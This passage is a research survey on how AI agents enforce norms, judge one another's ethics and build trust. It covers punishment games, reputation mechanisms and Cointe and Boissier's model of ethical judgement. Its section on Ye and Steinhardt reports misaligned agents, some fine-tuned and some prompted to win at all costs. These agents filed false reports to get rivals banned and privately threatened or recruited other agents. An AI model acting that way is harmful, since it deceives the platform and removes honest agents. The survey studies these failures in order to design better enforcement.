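The two o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, mostly avoided the sanctioning group and often contributed nothing. One o1-mini agent explained that without sanctions, contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, likewise found across six games that reasoning models cooperated less and enforced norms less. The reasoning model o3-mini, at medium effort, was an exception. It always chose the sanctioning group and never free-rode, and its agents kept contributing about half their tokens. The o1-preview figures come from a single run, and all these models date from early 2025 or before.

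Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. This may be partly because a reward moves one token from one agent to another, with no net loss to the group, while a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Such rewards suit a group that already cooperates, but they may not restrain an agent set on exploiting it. The experiment did not test this, because each group consisted of copies of one model. Anagnou and Salge describe a donation game by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could spend resources to punish others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than without the option, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they lost resources.

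### Disapproval as a milder sanction

Agents can also react to a violation in ways milder than a fine or a fight. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) compared three such reactions before language-model agents became common in this research. The simulated pandemic began with 30 of 100 agents infected, and the agents moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic. The norm prohibited infected agents from entering public places. A healthy agent could sanction a violator by having it sent into quarantine, "tell" it what penalty to expect, or "hint" at disapproval by acting coldly.

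The agents learned by trial and error from numerical rewards. They counted a tell as half as bad as a sanction and a hint as 30% as bad. Tzeng and colleagues kept the total amount of information equal across societies, so that agents with more kinds of signal did not receive more signals. Agents that learned from hints as well as sanctions settled on the norm faster, suffered fewer penalties and met more of their goals. But the designers had set the weight of a hint, so the study could not show whether agents would treat coldness as a penalty without being programmed to.

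They also assumed that every signal was honest, although observers mistook a healthy agent for an ill one a fifth of the time. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, made the same assumption in a model of cars at an intersection. Each car started with no view on whether to go or wait in a conflict, and repeated payoffs gradually made one choice obligatory or prohibited. Experienced cars always truthfully shared what they had learned with newcomers that had the same goals.

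Mild signals seem to have had little effect on Moltbook, a live social network where some 2.6 million language-model agents post, comment and vote. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, analysed the content of posts over time and found that agents barely adapted to the votes they received or to the agents they talked with. An upvote may not have mattered to these agents in the way a lost token matters in a game. The study measured what agents wrote about, not whether they obeyed any norm, so it casts doubt on whether norms can emerge through mild feedback but does not rule it out.

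### Agreeing on what to punish

Peers that punish by different standards may only add to the disorder. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (October 2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let language-model agents agree on a standard as they went along. The agents fished from a shared lake whose stock regrew between rounds, without being told how their actions would affect their long-term payoff. Some started with an altruistic belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", others with a selfish one about maximising their catch.

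In each round, the agents chose how hard to fish, and each could then use some of its own resources to punish another. They also saw how well some of their peers had done, which let them imitate the successful ones. Finally, each agent proposed a one-sentence norm, and they all voted. The winning norm applied in the next round. It set no numerical limit that a program could check, so each agent decided for itself whether a neighbour had broken it. A society failed as soon as the fish ran out or one agent starved, and the runs stopped after 50 rounds.

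To find out what sustained cooperation, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about peers' success, or both.

| What agents could use | Mean survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Vote and peers' success | About 23 |
| Peers' success only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The second figure is calculated from the reported average of 21.0 over all four versions, assuming the same number of runs for each. The agents apparently could punish each other in every version. If so, peer punishment achieved little without an agreed norm, and agreeing on a norm helped more than copying successful neighbours. Copying may even have done harm, since an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock collapses. The benefit of voting depended on the model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o societies lasted 16.7 rounds on average, and societies of the other two models lasted 32.3.

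Punishment did matter in a preliminary test with simple rule-based agents, which used a numerical limit. Cooperation declined faster when the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds. The choice of model mattered more than the ethics an agent started with. In the version with fast-growing fish, differences between models explained 28% of the variation in survival, compared with 2% for the initial mix of altruistic and selfish agents. An agent given an ethical belief in its prompt may therefore not act on it for long.

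### False reports against competitors

An agent that competes with its neighbours can gain from accusing the innocent. In July 2026, Ye and Steinhardt studied this problem in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using three simulated environments, each with norms adapted from real policies.

| Environment | What each agent does in a round | Reward | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Advertises a product in a post | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
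| Chatbots | Answers the same request as a rival | 1 if most of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishery | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared stock of 3,000 | Fish caught | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

The first two environments had 16 to 64 agents and the fishery had 4 to 20. Most runs lasted 15 rounds. Agents could report one another for violating a norm, and the prompt included a warning that a report might get its target banned. A banned agent earned nothing from then on.

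Each population was half compliant and half non-compliant agents. The researchers made the non-compliant agents in four ways. In the first, they fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly. The compliant agents in these runs had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In the other three, the researchers used a prompt to tell the agent to win at all costs, to hint that it could use enforcement to get rid of rivals, or to tell it outright to use it that way. The compliant agents in those runs had a friendly prompt.

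At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. The fine-tuned agents violated far more norms than their compliant counterparts, despite instructions to obey them. On social media and among the chatbots, they also filed a much larger share of false reports. One wrote that it would report an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as non-compliant ones.

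In the fishery, by contrast, most of the fine-tuned agents' reports were accurate. An advertiser gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, but a fisher gains most from the removal of one that overfishes. Fishers therefore have a selfish reason to report the agents that break the norm. Agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt reported rivals whether or not they overfished, and filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

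The same pattern appeared with another model, GPT-OSS-120B. More training on the harmful data led to more false reports, but the number of competitors made no clear difference. A few fine-tuned agents also used private messages to threaten rivals or to recruit other agents to report them.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms that all rely on voluntary reports and remove agents found guilty. The mechanisms differ only in how they handle a report.

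The Naive rule, just described, removes every reported agent. Checked first passes the report to a verifier, a small language model that receives the norms, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The verifier outputs 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if uncertain and 0 for no violation, and Checked removes the accused agent only if the output is 1. False reporters risk nothing under Checked and can try again in the next round. Backfire also removes any reporter whose report the verifier rejects, even if the reporter made an honest mistake.

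The other two, RepVote and EscRepVote, keep a reliability score for each agent. The platform computes this score from the verifier's decisions, so agents do not pass it to one another as they would a reputation. When one agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused. Once this total reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the accused, the platform updates the scores of every agent that contributed a report, and the total returns to zero.

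The score *ρ* of an agent with *v* accepted and *f* rejected reports is

*ρ* = (*α* + *v*) / (*α* + *β* + *v* + *φ*(*f*)).

The constants *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 treat a newcomer as though it already had two accepted reports and one rejected. This prior gives it a score of 2/3, enough to trigger a check with a single report. The function *φ* determines how heavily rejected reports count. RepVote updates symmetrically, with *φ*(*f*) = *f*. An asymmetric version, which the paper analyses but does not include among the five mechanisms, has *φ*(*f*) = *kf*, with a penalty factor *k* of 3. EscRepVote makes each rejected report more expensive than the one before. The first counts *k*, the second 2*k*, the third 3*k*, and in total

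*φ*(*f*) = *k* × *f*(*f* + 1)/2.

Take an agent with four accepted and four rejected reports. The numerator is 2 + 4 = 6 in each case.

| Updating | *φ*(4) | Score | Reports at this score needed for a check | Accepted reports needed to offset the four rejected ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 4 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 2 | 8 |
| Asymmetric | 12 | 6/19 = 0.32 | 3 | 24 |
| Escalating | 30 | 6/37 = 0.16 | 5 | 60 |

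The last column gives the total number of accepted reports at which the agent's score returns to 2/3, which shows how hard it is to repair a bad record by mixing true reports with false ones. If a constant share *p* of an agent's reports is false, its symmetric score tends towards 1 − *p* as reports accumulate, so the agent can stay above 2/3 indefinitely if fewer than one report in three is false. With asymmetric updating, the score tends towards (1 − *p*)/(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*), and fewer than one report in seven can be false. Under escalation, the penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports while the credit for true ones grows only in proportion to their number, so the score tends to zero for any *p* above zero.

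These results describe a single agent that lies at a steady rate and a verifier that makes no mistakes. An agent could instead get 60 reports accepted and then rely on that record when filing four false reports against its most dangerous rivals.

### Results in twelve settings

The three environments and four kinds of non-compliant agent give twelve settings, with eight runs of each configuration. After each run, Ye and Steinhardt used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to determine which agents had violated a norm at least once. They then plotted, round by round, the share of violators that a mechanism had removed against the share of compliant agents it had removed. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give. A result of 1 means the mechanism does no better than chance, and higher is better.

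| Mechanism | Lowest result | Highest result | Settings ranked first | Settings ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 | 3 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 | 11 |

Backfire ranked first in five of the six settings where a prompt hinted at or demanded false reports, because agents given those prompts soon filed a report that the verifier rejected. But among chatbots with fine-tuned agents, it scored 0.72, worse than removing agents at random. Compliant agents sometimes file mistaken reports, and the verifier sometimes makes mistakes too. Backfire removes the reporter in either case. EscRepVote never removes an agent for reporting. It only reduces the weight of that agent's later reports and relies on others to expose its violations. It also used less verifier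 computation than Checked in eight settings.

A platform rarely knows what kind of misbehaviour to expect, which favours EscRepVote, but some of EscRepVote's leads are small. In the one setting where it came third, it scored 3.25 against 3.26 for RepVote and 3.38 for Checked. Results also varied considerably between runs. In a separate test with four runs per setting, raising the penalty factor from 1 to 3, 5 and 7 changed the results in one setting from 4.43 to 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64. A factor of 3 was best in six of nine settings, but such large swings suggest that differences of a few tenths mean little.

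### Sincere reporters with different ethics

The study divides agents into good and bad and treats a report as either true or false. This requires an agreed standard of what counts as a violation, but many of the study's norms leave room for disagreement. For example, chatbots must be "helpful", advertisers must not shame users about their bodies, and fishers must err on the side of conservation when effects are unclear. If an agent reports a rival's post in good faith as degrading but the verifier considers it harmless, the platform records the report as false.

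Even judges that apply the same written norms disagree often enough to matter. Ye and Steinhardt compared GPT-5 mini's judgements with those of a more expensive system built on GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 89% of agents on social media, 81% among the chatbots and 82% in the fishery. If a reporter judged like the expensive system and the verifier like GPT-5 mini, the verifier would reject 24% of the reporter's accusations on social media (83 of 341), 20% among the chatbots and 24% in the fishery.

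With a fifth of its reports rejected, a sincere agent would keep a symmetric score of about 0.8, well above the 2/3 it started with. Under escalation, its score would fall to 0.37 after 20 reports and 0.12 after 100, even though the verifier would have accepted 80 of those 100. Escalation stops a liar from restoring its score, but it also silences an honest agent that steadily disagrees with the verifier.

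These percentages are only a rough guide. The two judges assessed each agent over a whole run rather than one report at a time, and the expensive one read complete transcripts, so some of the gap comes from better information rather than a different standard. On the other hand, the verifier that handled reports during the runs was a far smaller model than either judge. Both judges were also given the same norms, and agents with different ethics would probably disagree more.

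A reliability score reduces the influence of agents that are stricter than the enforced rule, but not of more lenient ones. In the Sherwood Forest example, suppose the verifier enforces Little John's rule, which forbids stealing from the poor. Friar Tuck, who objects to all stealing, reports four thefts from poor people and four from rich ones. All eight thefts took place and his reports are sincere, but the verifier rejects the four about rich victims. Under EscRepVote, his score drops to 0.16, the same as that of an agent that invented four of its eight accusations. His later reports then carry little weight, even when the victim is poor. If the verifier enforced the friar's rule instead, Little John would lose no influence, because every theft he objects to also breaks that rule. He would leave thefts from the rich unreported, but no mechanism penalises silence.

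The other mechanisms treat the friar differently. Under Naive, a single report from him removes a thief who robs only the rich, so his ethics become binding on everyone. Checked ignores his rejected reports but still considers his later ones. Backfire removes him after his first rejected report. He could protect himself by learning what the verifier accepts and reporting only that, which would mean following the platform's norm without endorsing it. In the study, however, agents saw only a list of banned agents, not the verifier's decisions on their own reports.

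A platform could reduce the unfairness by asking the verifier separately whether the reported act took place and whether it broke a norm, then lowering a reporter's score only for inventing facts. It could also stop counting the verifier's "uncertain" answers against the reporter, as the study's mechanisms appear to do. But a dishonest agent could exploit this leniency by reporting true facts about its rivals and claiming to object to them on moral grounds. The platform or the other agents could expose it by checking whether it objects to the same conduct in agents it does not compete with, but they would need some idea of the ethics it claims to follow.

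## How one agent judges another's ethics and decides whether to trust it

Agents also need some idea of one another's ethics when they choose partners. If the hospital's monitoring agent sees the physician's assistant pass a record to a pharmacist, it has to work out whether that was wrong and by whose rules, and then decide whether to send the assistant anything again.

In 2016, Cointe and colleagues designed an "ethical judgement process" that an agent runs on its own situation to choose an action. To judge another agent, it runs the process again, if possible with some of the other agent's beliefs or rules in place of its own, and compares the result with what the other agent did.

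### From beliefs to a rightful action

The process has four stages.

| Stage | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The state of the world | The agent's beliefs and desires |
| Evaluation | Beliefs, desires and known actions | The desirable actions and the possible actions |
| Goodness | Beliefs, desires, known actions, value supports and moral rules | The moral actions |
| Rightness | The desirable, possible and moral actions, the ethical principles and their ranking | The rightful actions |

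The goodness stage does not depend on the evaluation stage, so an action can be moral even if the agent is unwilling and unable to perform it. For example, giving to the poor is moral even for an agent that has no money. The stages share a vocabulary, or ontology, that lists the moral values, such as generosity, and the possible valuations, such as moral, amoral and immoral.

A value support specifies which action promotes a value, and in what situation. Cointe and colleagues write one support for generosity as

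⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩.

Here α can be any agent, so an agent promotes generosity by giving to anyone it believes to be poor. A value may need several supports. For example, honesty could require an agent to avoid stating what it disbelieves and to speak up when someone else believes something different.

The notation for a moral rule gives a situation, then an action or a value, then a valuation:

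⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩

⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩

The rule about killing specifies an action but no value, while the rule about liars specifies only a value and so covers every action that supports honesty towards a liar. Designers can use this notation to express virtue ethics through general rules about values, deontology through specific rules about actions, and consequentialism through rules about the states that actions bring about. In the hospital, both agents might accept that withholding a record without the patient's consent supports privacy, but only the monitoring agent might have a rule that makes privacy matter in an emergency.

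An ethical principle is a function that returns true or false for each action. Agents usually have several principles and rank them, because one is often not enough to select a single action.

### The hidden person

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a case adapted from Benjamin Constant's argument against Immanuel Kant's ethics. Agent A, with B's knowledge, hides in agent B's house from agent C, who wants to kill A. C asks B where A is and threatens to kill B if B does not cooperate. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B wants to avoid trouble with C. B can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

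B has three principles:

- P1: do an action if it is possible and at least one moral rule or desire motivates it.
- P2: avoid an action if at least one moral rule forbids it.
- P3: follow the doctrine of double effect. It permits an act with a bad effect only if the act itself is good or indifferent, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the reason for acting is grave enough.

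| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| Lie | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Refuse to answer | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

B ranks P3 first, then P2, then P1, and compares the actions lexicographically, using each lower principle only to break ties left by those above it. P3 rules out lying. Telling the truth and refusing to answer are still tied, so B turns to P2, which rules out telling the truth because it would help a murderer. B therefore refuses to answer. If B considered only P3, it would face a dilemma between telling the truth and refusing.

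The example shows how lexicographic comparison works, but the ranking does not affect the outcome, because refusing satisfies all three principles and would win in any order. In the table, telling the truth satisfies every principle that lying does, plus P3, so if B could not refuse, it would betray A under any ranking. Constant meant his case to make that answer look wrong. The problem lies in the table's entries rather than the procedure, since it is debatable whether B's own safety is a grave enough reason to reveal where A is. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their principles need more precise definitions.

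### Robin Hood's choice

The ranking does matter in their Robin Hood program. They wrote it in Answer Set Programming, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. The characters can give, steal, tax, court or wait. Robin Hood believes Paul is the only poor agent. He wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and his moral rule is that generosity to the poor is good. He has six ranked principles, and the table shows how four of his options fare under the top three.

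| Option | 1. Possible, desirable and moral | 2. Possible, moral and not undesirable | 3. Possible, desirable and not immoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | No | Yes | No |
| Steal from Prince John | No | No | Yes |
| Court Marian | No | No | Yes |
| Give to Peter | No | No | No |

No option satisfies Robin Hood's top principle, and only giving to Paul satisfies the next one, so he gives to Paul. If he swapped the second and third principles but kept the same beliefs, desires and moral rules, he would no longer help the poor. He would have to choose between courting Marian and stealing from Prince John or Peter, and his remaining principles would not break the tie.

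### Blind, partially informed and fully informed judgement

Robin Hood's judgement of Little John's gift to Peter depends on how much he knows about Little John. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgement and subdivide the partially informed kind by what the judge knows.

| Judgement | What the judge takes from the other agent | What the judge can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Only the observed act | Whether the act is right by the judge's own beliefs, desires and ethics |
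| Partially informed: situation | Beliefs and desires | Whether the judge would approve of the act in the other's position |
| Partially informed: theory of the good | Value supports and moral rules | Whether the act fits the other's moral rules, such as a physician's professional code |
| Partially informed: theory of the right | Ethical principles and their ranking | Whether the two agents resolve conflicts in the same way |
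| Fully informed | All of these | Whether the other agent lives up to its own ethics |

Robin Hood's blind judgement of the gift was unfavourable, because his own rightful action was to give to Paul. His partially informed judgement, which used Little John's beliefs about who was poor, was favourable. For a fully informed judgement, the researchers also replaced Robin Hood's desires, moral rules and principles with Little John's, so that he could reproduce Little John's entire reasoning and compare the two verdicts.

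The program's blind judgement is harsh because it classes every act as unethical unless it matches the judge's own best option. Robin Hood would also have judged Little John unethical for waiting or for courting Marian, although Robin Hood's moral rules forbid neither. A blind judge also applies its own desires to an agent that may have different ones. Under a milder rule, the judge would condemn only acts that its moral rules class as immoral. The general model can express this rule because it records separately whether an act is moral and whether it is rightful.

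### Separating factual from moral disagreement

Switching beliefs showed that Robin Hood and Little John disagreed about facts, and an agent can diagnose other disputes with the same kind of substitution. If the judge's verdict changes when it adopts the other agent's beliefs, the dispute is at least partly factual. If the verdict changes only when the judge adopts the other agent's moral rules, the dispute is about the good. If the judge must adopt the other agent's principles or its ranking of them before the verdict changes, that points to a dispute about the right.

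But changing one input at a time can miss a dispute that has two sources. Suppose the monitoring agent did not report a glucose reading, and the physician's assistant wants to know why. The monitoring agent recorded 180 and reports anything above 300. The assistant's data show 400, and its rule requires a report above 150.

| Reading | Assistant's rule: report above 150 | Monitoring agent's rule: report above 300 |
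|---|---|---|
| 400, from the assistant's data | Wrong not to report | Wrong not to report |
| 180, from the monitoring agent's data | Wrong not to report | Right not to report |

The assistant condemns the silence if it substitutes only the reading or only the rule, but finds no fault if it substitutes both. If it had stopped after substituting the reading, it would have wrongly concluded that the dispute had nothing to do with facts, because both agents would have reported the reading if they had known it was 400.

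An agent can judge another's action favourably based on the other's beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. For example, Robin Hood can excuse Little John's gift to Peter without knowing whether Peter is poor. He would have to look into Peter's finances to find out. If Little John was careless about the facts, he might deserve blame for that rather than for the gift.

### From single judgements to an image

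One act is thin evidence for deciding whether to cooperate. In their 2018 report, Boissier and colleagues therefore extended the process to sequences of acts. The judge observes another agent's behaviour over a period and sorts the acts into those that conform to an ethics and those that do not. It then computes

*E* = (total weight of the conforming acts) / (total weight of all judged acts),

which lies between 0 and 1. The weights can depend on how recent an act is, how serious its consequences were, or some other criterion. The judge then translates *E* into one of a few ordered labels, such as improper, neutral and congruent. Boissier and colleagues mention 0.75 as a possible minimum for congruent. The program they built labels anything below 0.4 improper, anything from 0.4 up to 0.6 neutral, and anything higher congruent, and they call these cut-offs arbitrary. The label is the judge's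 image of the other agent.

The result can depend on the weights. Suppose the assistant disclosed six records without consent and then, after an update, handled four properly. With equal weights, *E* is 4/10 = 0.4, which is neutral. If each of the four recent acts counts three times as much as an old one, *E* rises to 12/18, or about 0.67, and the image becomes congruent. Weighting by seriousness can instead lower *E*. An agent with nine proper acts and one leak to an insurer has an *E* of 0.9 with equal weights, but only 9/29, or about 0.31, if the leak counts twenty times as much as a proper act.

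An ethical image covers all of the judge's ethics, so an act conforms only if the judge finds it rightful. A moral image covers a chosen set of moral rules, and an act conforms if its valuation under those rules reaches a chosen threshold. A tolerant judge might accept amoral acts as well as moral ones, while a strict judge would accept only moral acts. A judge has one ethical image of another agent but can have many moral images of it. For example, the monitoring agent's moral images of the assistant might be congruent for rules about honesty and improper for rules about privacy.

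Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that this record of conforming and non-conforming acts cannot show why a judge found an agent's behaviour unethical. The two may differ in their principles, moral rules or beliefs about the situation. A judge's factual errors can therefore accumulate. If Little John gives to Peter every week and Robin Hood judges each gift blindly, Little John's image falls towards zero even though the two have the same attitude to poverty. More observations would make Robin Hood more confident in his mistaken judgement.

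### From an image to trust

Boissier and colleagues treat trust as a disposition to cooperate. Once the judge's image of another agent reaches a chosen threshold, the judge comes to believe it can trust that agent, either in general or on particular moral rules. It can then use this belief when deciding whether to delegate a task, share information or trade. A judge that has observed nothing has no image, since *E* would be 0/0, and has to rely on something else, such as the other agent's reputation.

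Trust also affects the judging agent's own ethics, because whether an act is acceptable can depend on the partner. A designer can define responsibility so that delegating a task is responsible only if the agent receiving it is trusted, which makes it irresponsible to delegate to an agent known for unethical behaviour. Another rule could make it immoral to be dishonest towards an agent trusted as honest.

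Since judging and trusting are actions, an agent can also have moral rules about them. A tolerant agent uses a low moral threshold until it has seen enough of another agent's behaviour, and a forgiving agent gives recent acts a high weight. *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents* (Bonnet, 2023) contrasts forgiveness with intransigence, which means trusting only agents whose behaviour the judge finds ethical. Its example is intransigence towards agents on which human lives depend. The monitoring agent could be intransigent about insulin doses and more forgiving about late appointment reminders.

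### A simulated asset market

The researchers tested their model on a simulated financial market. In an earlier version, described in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier used the judgement process only to guide an agent's own trades. The market had ten agents per asset that placed random orders to create activity, eight speculators without ethics, and two ethical agents. Each started with a random portfolio worth about €500.

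The ethical agents believed that the French energy company EDF produced nuclear power and that Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, had an environmental label. According to their value supports, trading EDF shares supported the fight against climate change but went against the promotion of renewable energy, so it was both moral and immoral. All three of their principles ruled out any action that was immoral in any respect, so the ethical agent whose portfolio the researchers charted never bought or sold EDF shares. It mostly traded Legrand shares, the only ones it considered moral to trade. It traded other shares when it expected a profit and had no moral trade available.

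In this design, one moral objection outweighs any number of moral reasons in favour. Cointe and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the judgement process has no degrees of desire or rightfulness, so the agents could not weigh EDF's contribution to the climate against its failure to promote renewable energy.

The later market, which Boissier and colleagues describe, also had agents judge other agents. It ran on JaCaMo, a platform for programming agents with explicit beliefs and goals. *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l'éthique* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) describes one market with six assets, random starting portfolios and full disclosure of trading information. Some agents traded at random, each in one or more assigned assets. The ethical agents formed three groups with different theories of the good. Bonnet's chart of the results labels one group "eco-responsible"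 and another "political benevolence".

The ethical agents decided what was profitable by comparing a share's average price over the last 20 minutes with its average over the last 40. If the shorter average was higher, they classed buying as profitable, and otherwise selling. They reversed this rule when the price moved more than two standard deviations from its average. They then used moral rules and ethical principles to determine which of the profitable trades were right.

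Whenever a buyer and a seller completed a trade, the other agents received a message and updated their images of both, giving every act the same weight. The published results show one judge's scores for the other agents over time. Agents with the same ethics as the judge kept similar scores, while the scores of the other ethical agents slowly converged on values that reflected their behaviour. Random traders stayed at 1.0 if they dealt only in assets the judge approved of, and at 0.0 if they dealt only in assets it condemned.

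So the judge could tell groups with different ethics apart by watching their trades. But agents with no ethics got a perfect score because they happened to be assigned to the right shares. If someone reassigned such a trader to nuclear power, its score would start to fall only after it had made trades the judge condemned. In this model, the judge checks whether behaviour conforms to an ethics and does not consider intentions, so its image of an agent cannot show whether the agent endorses a norm or complies by accident.

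The experiment also did not test whether trust leads to better cooperation. Boissier and colleagues report how the scores changed, but they do not compare the profits or conduct of agents that used trust with those of agents that did not. The market would have suited that comparison poorly, because its order book matches buyers with sellers by price and leaves traders little choice of partner.

### What a judge has to know

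Every kind of judgement except blind judgement requires information about the other agent's mind. Cointe and colleagues don't specify whether the judge gets it by asking, by inference or from common knowledge. Asking is the easiest, but it gives the judged agent a reason to lie. Little John could claim he thought Peter was poor when he really wanted to help a friend. Robin Hood could check the claim against Little John's other acts. If Little John had tried to borrow money from Peter the same week, the claim would be hard to believe.

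The model also assumes that all agents share an ontology. They may disagree about which acts are generous, since each has its own value supports, but they must all have the value "generosity" and the same scale of valuations. Two firms that build agents separately may define values differently. If "privacy" means secure storage to the assistant but the patient's consent to the monitoring agent, the assistant can sincerely claim to respect privacy while doing what the monitoring agent forbids. Exchanging value supports would reveal the difference if both agents describe actions and situations in the same terms.

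Another drawback of explicit rules is that an agent with a fixed knowledge base cannot adapt to unknown situations or to changes in a society's ethics, as Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin point out in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (2023). *Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique* (2021) describes one response, in which judging agents act as teachers. The judges evaluated agents learning to distribute energy in a simulated electricity grid, and the learners came to comply with the judges' rules, even when those rules changed. Chaput lists a later framework, AJAR, in which judges that reason with arguments supply the learners' rewards. Using judges as teachers works only if the learners train on the judges' verdicts, which a hospital cannot require of agents that other firms have already built.

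The evidence on trust between strangers is still limited to small demonstrations. *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* left judging other agents to future work, and *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, which presents the model with images and trust, describes its market as a proof of concept. In 2023, Chaput and colleagues, including one of the original designers, still called a trust indicator based on ethical judgement a possible long-term objective.

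### Judging language-model agents

A language-model agent typically has no explicit store of beliefs or moral rules for a judge to copy into its own process. The judge can ask the agent to describe its ethics, but the answer is another output of the model. It may be a plausible justification that played no part in the choice, so even an agent that is not trying to deceive may give the wrong reasons. A judge that relied on them could run a fully informed judgement of an ethics that the agent does not follow.

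Blind judgement avoids this problem because it uses only the act. A judge can also treat the agent's account as a prediction and test it. If the assistant claims that it never discloses a record without consent, the monitoring agent can build a moral image of it from that one rule, paying special attention to cases where disclosure would have been convenient. A high score would show that the assistant's behaviour fits the rule in the cases observed, but the rule may not be what causes the behaviour, so the assistant might still act differently in a new kind of case.

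An agent also needs memory to form an image of another agent. Dignum and Dignum note that most current agentic systems treat each interaction as new and keep no lasting record of how others behaved. Such an agent would have to judge the assistant from scratch every time, unless a developer added a record of past judgements.

Language models may rate one another's trustworthiness by how similar their values are, rather than by judging conduct against ethical standards. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) used prompts to give agents various values, then had pairs of them talk and rate each other. Pairs with more similar values tended to report more trust and closeness, whatever the language or conversation task. The agents had only talked, so they based their trust on apparent agreement rather than on each other's past actions. An agent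 could presumably win such trust easily by adopting its partner's moral language.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports that agents in repeated negotiations used other criteria, mainly consistency and willingness to compromise, and revised them from one episode to the next. When agents distrusted a proposer, they discounted its reasons and stopped counting on its vote. Consistency and compromise are useful in a negotiating partner, but neither is a measure of ethics. For example, an agent that refuses to trade away a patient's privacy would score well on consistency and badly on compromise. These criteria come from the agents' own written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their trust.

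### Trusting an agent that is faithful to a rejected ethics

A fully informed judge may find that another agent follows its own ethics perfectly and that those ethics are wrong. Boissier and colleagues ask whether one agent should consider another ethical when each strictly follows its own rules, but they do not answer the question. However, their definitions allow a judge to score the same behaviour twice, once for conformity with the judge's ethics and once for fidelity to the other agent's.

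An agent's scores for conformity and for faithfulness to its own ethics can differ widely. A trader that picks approved shares at random conforms perfectly but has no ethics of its own. An ethical trader from another group might conform only half the time but always follow its own rules. The random trader is the better partner for a judge that wants to avoid condemned trades today. The ethical trader is more predictable if conditions change, because the judge can work out from its rules which trades it will refuse.

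An agent's predictability is a reason to rely on it only if its ethics leads to acts the judge can accept. An agent that faithfully follows a harmful rule will reliably do harm, while a less faithful one might hesitate. Fidelity is also easy for an agent whose ethics permits nearly everything, so the judge learns something from an agent's fidelity only if the agent's rules sometimes require it to give up something it wants.

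A judge therefore does better to decide task by task than to trust or distrust an agent as a whole. Moral images make this possible, since each covers a chosen set of rules. Suppose the assistant ranks health above privacy and always acts accordingly. The monitoring agent can trust it to pass on an urgent warning, because both agents' ethics require that, and the assistant's fidelity makes it likely to do so even when this is inconvenient. The monitoring agent should not send it a record that the patient wants kept from the pharmacist, because that same fidelity will lead the assistant to disclose the record whenever it believes this would improve the patient's health.

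## Reputation when the raters disagree about right and wrong

The monitoring agent can form its own image only of agents it has observed. It has to ask others about an agent it has never met, such as one sent by a pharmacy. A reputation adds this testimony to an agent's own image. Much of the testimony is gossip, which *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* defines as communication about someone who is absent or unaware of it. Testimony covers far more agents than any one agent could watch, but witnesses often pass on a verdict based on their own ethics rather than a description of what happened. A warning that the pharmacy's agent "behaves badly" may mean that it leaks records or that it refuses to share them.

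### Helping strangers for the sake of reputation

Reputation can sustain cooperation through indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. Researchers study it with the donation game. One agent, the donor, can give up an amount *c* so that another, the recipient, gains a larger amount *b*. Everyone is better off if all donors help, but each donor keeps *c* by refusing, and a recipient it never meets again cannot return the help.

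Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove that self-interested agents always refuse if only the recipient learns what the donor did and the two never meet again. The result changes if everyone learns of it. Suppose agents alternate between the two roles, and nobody helps an agent that has ever refused. If an agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, helping every time is worth

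−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²).

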